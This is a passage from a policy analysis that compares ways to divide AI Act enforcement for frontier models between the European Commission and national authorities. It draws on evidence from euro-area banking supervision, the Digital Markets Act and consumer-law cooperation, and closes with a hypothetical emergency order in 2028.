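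The shortage of specialists is a good reason to keep them in one team, but a weaker reason to let one authority make all the decisions. A joint team could test a model and give the same results to the Commission and to national authorities, and the national authorities could press for action if the Commission did nothing. This would need few extra specialists, since reading a test report takes less expertise than running the test.

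A shared team would still give everyone the same information, so a company that misled it would mislead every authority at once. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the protection comes from each supervisor knowing something the others do not. Rost rates the AI Act's structure as adequately resilient because other authorities may compensate if one fails, but for frontier models no other authority has the power to do so. A second team outside the Commission could provide some of this protection by repeating a sample of the tests. A team of 12 would increase the current number of evaluators by a third, and most of its members would probably have to come from the same companies and research groups that the AI Office recruits from.

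## Other ways to divide enforcement, compared

In banking, the EU already uses joint teams of central and national specialists. Until 2014, national authorities supervised the euro area's banks. After the financial crisis, governments created the Single Supervisory Mechanism, and in November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over the supervision of about 130 large banks, while smaller banks stayed with national authorities. According to *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022), a bank moves to the ECB if its assets exceed €30 billion or are worth at least 20% of its home country's GDP. The second test matters in small countries, where the failure of a medium-sized bank could damage the whole economy.

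Suppose an Italian bank with €100 billion in assets underestimates the risk of its loans. A joint team investigates and drafts a decision. Its members come from the ECB, the Italian authority and the authorities of other euro-area countries where the bank has subsidiaries. The ECB's Supervisory Board, where every participating country's authority has a seat, then votes on the draft. If the Board approves it, the decision takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. National officials take part in each stage, but the bank receives a single decision.

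The ECB can also take over the supervision of a smaller bank from a national authority. It did so in 2019 with PNB Banka in Latvia, and declared later that year that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The Latvian authority had asked for the takeover, so the case is not evidence that the ECB would override an unwilling authority.

### Did central supervision make a difference to banks?

All these banks follow the same capital rules, but supervisors have considerable discretion over the models that many banks use to calculate their own risks. Haselmann and colleagues compared how German supervisors and the ECB use this discretion. They looked at companies that borrowed both from a bank that moved to ECB supervision and from one that stayed under national supervision. Any change in a company's finances would affect both loans, so a new gap between the two banks' risk assessments should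 come from the change of supervisor.

After the ECB took over their supervision, banks raised their risk weights for the same borrower by about 7 percentage points compared with other banks. The risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when a bank calculates how much capital it needs. With a capital requirement of 10.5%, a 7-point increase means a bank needs €73,500 more capital for a €10 million loan.

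Supervision also became more uniform. Before the ECB took over, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than small banks for the same borrower, even though they lost more on those loans. The gap then disappeared. Haselmann and colleagues found no sign that national supervisors had been gentler with troubled banks, whereas in the American case leniency followed local unemployment. The German results look more like deference to big firms, which is closer to capture.

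Banks also reported higher risks when fewer members of the joint team came from their home country. Joint teams for AI could have the same problem if, for example, French officials dominated the team that examined Mistral.

Central supervision had drawbacks. The risk models of ECB-supervised banks became worse at predicting which of the banks' safer borrowers would default, which suggests that the ECB knew less about the banks than national supervisors had. When ECB-supervised and nationally supervised banks lent to the same company, the ECB-supervised banks also cut their lending by about 10% more, and riskier borrowers moved to smaller banks under national supervision. Under the AI Act, a model's maker might similarly leave a risky product for an independent customer to sell if the AI Office were much stricter than national authorities.

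Other research broadly agrees that the ECB was stricter. *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?* found that, among 746 European banks between 2011 and 2018, those under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with the rest. But some of the effect may have been temporary. *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2017) found that large banks cut lending more than small ones around the mechanism's launch to shrink their balance sheets and strengthen their capital.

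### National investigators under the Digital Markets Act

Under the Digital Markets Act, national authorities can help with investigations. But only the Commission can find that a gatekeeper has broken the rules and impose a penalty, as BTA, Bulgaria's national news agency, explains in *Implementation of Digital Markets Act in EU*.

A Dutch app developer might complain that an app store will not let it tell users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The Dutch competition authority can investigate if national law gives it the power, but it must inform the Commission before its first formal step. It then reports its findings to the Commission. If the Commission opens its own proceedings, the Dutch investigation under the Act ends.

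In 2025, the Commission fined two gatekeepers: Apple €500 million in a case about this practice, and Meta €200 million in a separate case (European Commission's *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (2026)). Both decisions came about 13 months after the Commission opened proceedings, much faster than the five-year average for an EU antitrust case. The Act's specific list of duties helps because the Commission does not have to define a market or prove that the conduct harmed competition.

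A national authority that finds a breach cannot punish it under the Act if the Commission decides not to act. Küsters found in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* that after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, overall enforcement activity rose by 18% but formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%. He thinks using enforcement as a bargaining chip in trade talks is incompatible with the Commission's role. The figures alone do not show that American pressure caused the fall, since a new law may need more formal decisions in its early days, and both fines came after the inauguration. Table.Media's *DMA review* (2026) reports that the Commission reviewed the Act in April 2026 and saw no need for reform, while the European Parliament wanted stronger enforcement.

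National authorities can still bring competition cases against gatekeepers, an option with no equivalent for the safety of frontier models.

### Why the Commission wants to enforce consumer law itself

In consumer law, national authorities cooperate, but nobody can make a decision for all of them. For example, an online shop might display false countdown timers throughout the EU. If the Commission suspects harm to consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, with at least two-thirds of the EU's population, it can alert the national authorities. They then have a month to decide whether to launch a coordinated action. If they launch one, they agree on a legal position and negotiate with the shop. If the shop refuses to change, each authority has to act under its own national law.

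This system has had some success. After airlines cancelled flights during the pandemic, 16 of them agreed to refund unused vouchers that they had imposed on passengers. But by July 2024 the authorities had not imposed any penalties in a coordinated action, according to the European Commission's *Application of Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2024). Cases could take years, some companies stalled, and some authorities lacked the staff to take part. Companies also complained that a settlement with the network did not prevent individual authorities from acting against them.

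Authorities also reached different results. Euroconsumers' *A Quantum Leap for European Consumer Enforcement* (2026) reports that Spain fined four airlines a combined €150 million for charging extra for hand luggage, while Italy did not find the practice illegal. In Belgium, complaints from 2024 were still pending. Consumer groups also warned the Italian and Spanish authorities in December 2022 about faulty anti-pollution systems in Citroën and Peugeot cars, and the manufacturer, Stellantis, made EU-wide commitments two years later. Euroconsumers campaigns for central enforcement and chose its own examples, but national authorities told the Commission about similar delays and inconsistencies.

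On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to investigate and fine companies directly in large cross-border cases. National authorities would get deadlines for key steps in joint cases, and non-EU companies would have to appoint a representative in the EU, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In cross-border cases, the maximum national fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. If a company earned €50 billion worldwide and €200 million in one country, the Commission could fine it up to €3 billion. That country's maximum fine could be as low as €8 million if the case concerned no other country.

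The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, but the main EU rules on unfair commercial practices are in a directive. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), part of the same package, would replace the 27 national laws that implement the directive with one regulation. The AI Act is already a regulation, so lawmakers could change who enforces it without first replacing national laws.

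The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree to the proposal. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, supports central enforcement of EU-wide cases, but only if the Commission is free from political influence and has enough staff and money (*Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU*, 2025). The AI Office would struggle to meet those conditions today.

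### Proposals for AI

In its June 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office a separate, independent EU body, partly to prevent fragmented application of the AI Act. That version of the Office would mainly have coordinated national authorities. The Office the EU eventually created has much stronger powers over companies but is part of the Commission. Zenner and Koomen, who compared national data protection fines, have since called for an independent enforcer for Europe's digital rules.

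An independent agency could have its own budget and a head whom the Commission could not dismiss for an unwelcome decision, which would make it harder for a trade commissioner to delay a case. However, since the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice has restricted how much discretion EU institutions can delegate to other bodies. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to restrict short selling, because the law set precise conditions for using it. So an AI agency could probably restrict a dangerous model under defined conditions, but a general power to decide which risks are acceptable would be harder to defend in court.

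Less drastic reforms would keep the AI Office where it is. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that Novelli and colleagues made recommendations about the Office's responsibilities and scope, and suggested a central coordination hub to strengthen the Act's governance. A hub could help officials trace faults in different products to the same model, but it could not order anyone to repair the model.

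The EU could also let the AI Board make binding decisions by majority vote, as data protection authorities can through their board. But the data protection board's members come from independent authorities, whereas the AI Board's members represent their governments. Binding votes would let member states overrule a lenient AI Office, but governments could also trade votes to protect a company.

Pooling national experts would be easier. If every member state lent the AI Office two specialists, its evaluation unit would grow from 36 people to 90. National authorities would also have people who had seen the tests firsthand and could challenge the Office's conclusions. But most countries would first have to find those specialists, and would then have fewer left to supervise products at home.

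According to European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources*, the Commission's 2030 Consumer Agenda mentions "potentially establishing an EU Market Surveillance Authority" for products. Such a body might help with AI in consumer goods sold across the EU, but frontier models already have a central supervisor.

### The case for national enforcement

National officials know things that a central office is likely to miss. For example, a model's safeguards may work worse in Estonian than in English, and Estonian officials are well placed to notice. The banking evidence supports this, since risk models became less informative in some respects under the ECB. However, local knowledge is most useful for overseeing products and much less useful for testing a model's dangerous abilities.

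Twenty-seven countries can also provide more investigators than the Commission. National authorities have adopted most EU competition decisions since 2004, and the Commission could hardly have handled all those cases alone. But dividing the work this way works best when there are many separate cases, and there are few frontier models. In consumer law, some national authorities could not spare the staff for joint cases.

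A second authority is valuable when the first one is slow or under pressure. If the AI Office failed to act on 10% of emergencies, and a second authority acted on half of those, the share that nobody acted on would fall to 5%. The benefit would be smaller if both authorities relied on the same tests or feared the same trade threats. A second authority would also sometimes restrict a safe model, so its powers would need limits.

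Finally, national authorities are closer to voters. A national parliament can change an authority's budget and question its head in the country's own language. The European Parliament can question the Commission and force all its members to resign together, but it can't dismiss one commissioner or the head of the AI Office. This argument for national enforcement is weakest when one country's decision affects the others. If Ireland cleared a model for the whole EU, voters in Finland would have no say over the Irish authority. Closer political control also makes it easier for a government to protect a local company.

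### The case for a single enforcer

The best arguments for central enforcement are that evaluators are scarce and that national authorities might issue conflicting orders about the same model. There is also evidence from German banking that a distant supervisor may treat large and small firms more equally. But a shared laboratory would also ease the shortage of evaluators, and a single enforcer's mistakes would apply in all 27 countries.

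A single enforcer can act quickly because it does not have to negotiate with 26 others first, a process that took a long time in the consumer cases. A central authority may still delay for lack of staff, evidence or political will. The Hugging Face case moved slowly even though the Commission was in sole charge.

Companies benefit from a single point of contact for questions, documents and complaints, though it is also convenient for lobbyists. Companies that went through coordinated consumer actions told the Commission they preferred one dialogue to as many as 27. For frontier AI, however, a single point of contact would cover only the AI Act, and companies would still answer to data protection and competition authorities, and perhaps to consumer authorities.

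### The designs side by side

For the supervision of a frontier model, the designs have roughly the following strengths and weaknesses.

| Design | Speed | Uniformity | Expertise | Resistance to capture | Cover when one authority fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition network | Slow, apart from temporary orders | Medium | Spread over many authorities | Good if several examine the company | Strong |
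| Data protection's one-stop shop | Slow, apart from temporary orders | High once the board votes | Uneven | Weak in the lead country, but others can object | Medium |
| AI Act's rules on models | Potentially fast | High | Pooled, but few staff | Good against local favouritism, weaker against trade threats | None with the power to act |
| Euro-area banking | Fast in emergencies | High for large banks | Pooled, with local staff | Strong, because the ECB is independent | The centre can replace a national authority, but not the reverse |
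| Digital Markets Act | Medium | High | Central, with national help | Similar to the AI Act | Weak, because national authorities can only investigate |
| Consumer cooperation today | Slow | Low | Uneven | Mixed | Medium, if another authority has the means to act |
| Consumer proposal of 2026 | Probably faster in large cases | Higher in large cases | More central | Depends on the Commission | Uncertain |
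| Independent EU agency | Depends on its emergency powers | High | Pooled | Stronger than the Commission against political pressure | None unless other authorities keep some power |

The ratings for banking might not apply to an AI authority that copied only the joint teams. The EU treaties protect the ECB's independence, and banks pay fees that finance its supervision. An AI authority without that legal protection and money would be easier to influence.

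### An urgent order to restrict a frontier model

One Monday in 2028, researchers show that a frontier model can help an untrained person shut down a hospital's computers. The provider, an American company with an office in Dublin, disputes the finding and keeps selling access to the model.

Under the current AI Act, the researchers can send their evidence to the AI Office, and the Commission might order interim measures within days. But the company could challenge the legal basis for the order, and nobody else could restrict the model under the Act if the Commission hesitated.

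Under a banking-style system, experts from several countries would already know the model and could draft the order together. The 48-hour deadline at the final stage would prevent a long delay there. In urgent cases, the ECB can also hear the company after the decision instead of before it. But the deadline starts only once there is a draft, so it would not help if the team or the board could not agree that the model was dangerous.

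If the EU divided enforcement as the Digital Markets Act does, a Finnish authority could collect evidence from the hospital and pass it to the Commission, but the Commission would be the only decision-maker. It could order temporary measures only after opening proceedings and consulting a committee of the member states.

Under the current consumer protection system, national authorities would have a month to decide whether to act together. Individual authorities could order temporary measures in the meantime, so the model might be available in Sweden but not in Finland. Under the 2026 proposal, the Commission could investigate the company directly, but fining it would not take the model offline.

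A competition-style network would also let Finland issue a temporary order without waiting for the other national authorities, but they would not have to follow it. Under the data protection urgency procedure, Finland could restrict the model at home and ask the board for a binding decision, which it must make within two weeks by simple majority. The urgency procedure comes closest to combining a fast national response with a common result.

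An independent agency might not be faster. In March 2018 ESMA agreed to ban the sale of binary options, a risky form of betting on prices, to ordinary investors, but the ban did not take effect until July and had to be renewed every three months. ESMA could act only where national authorities had not dealt with the threat adequately. A similar rule for AI could work in reverse, letting national authorities act temporarily if the AI Office had not.

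However, a national order would not protect the hospital very well. Finland could stop people in Finland from using the model, but somebody in Sweden could still use it to attack a Finnish hospital. Even an EU-wide order would not stop an attacker outside the EU unless the company restricted the model everywhere. For this kind of danger, a national order would be useful mainly if it forced the EU to decide quickly and pressured the company to fix the model itself.
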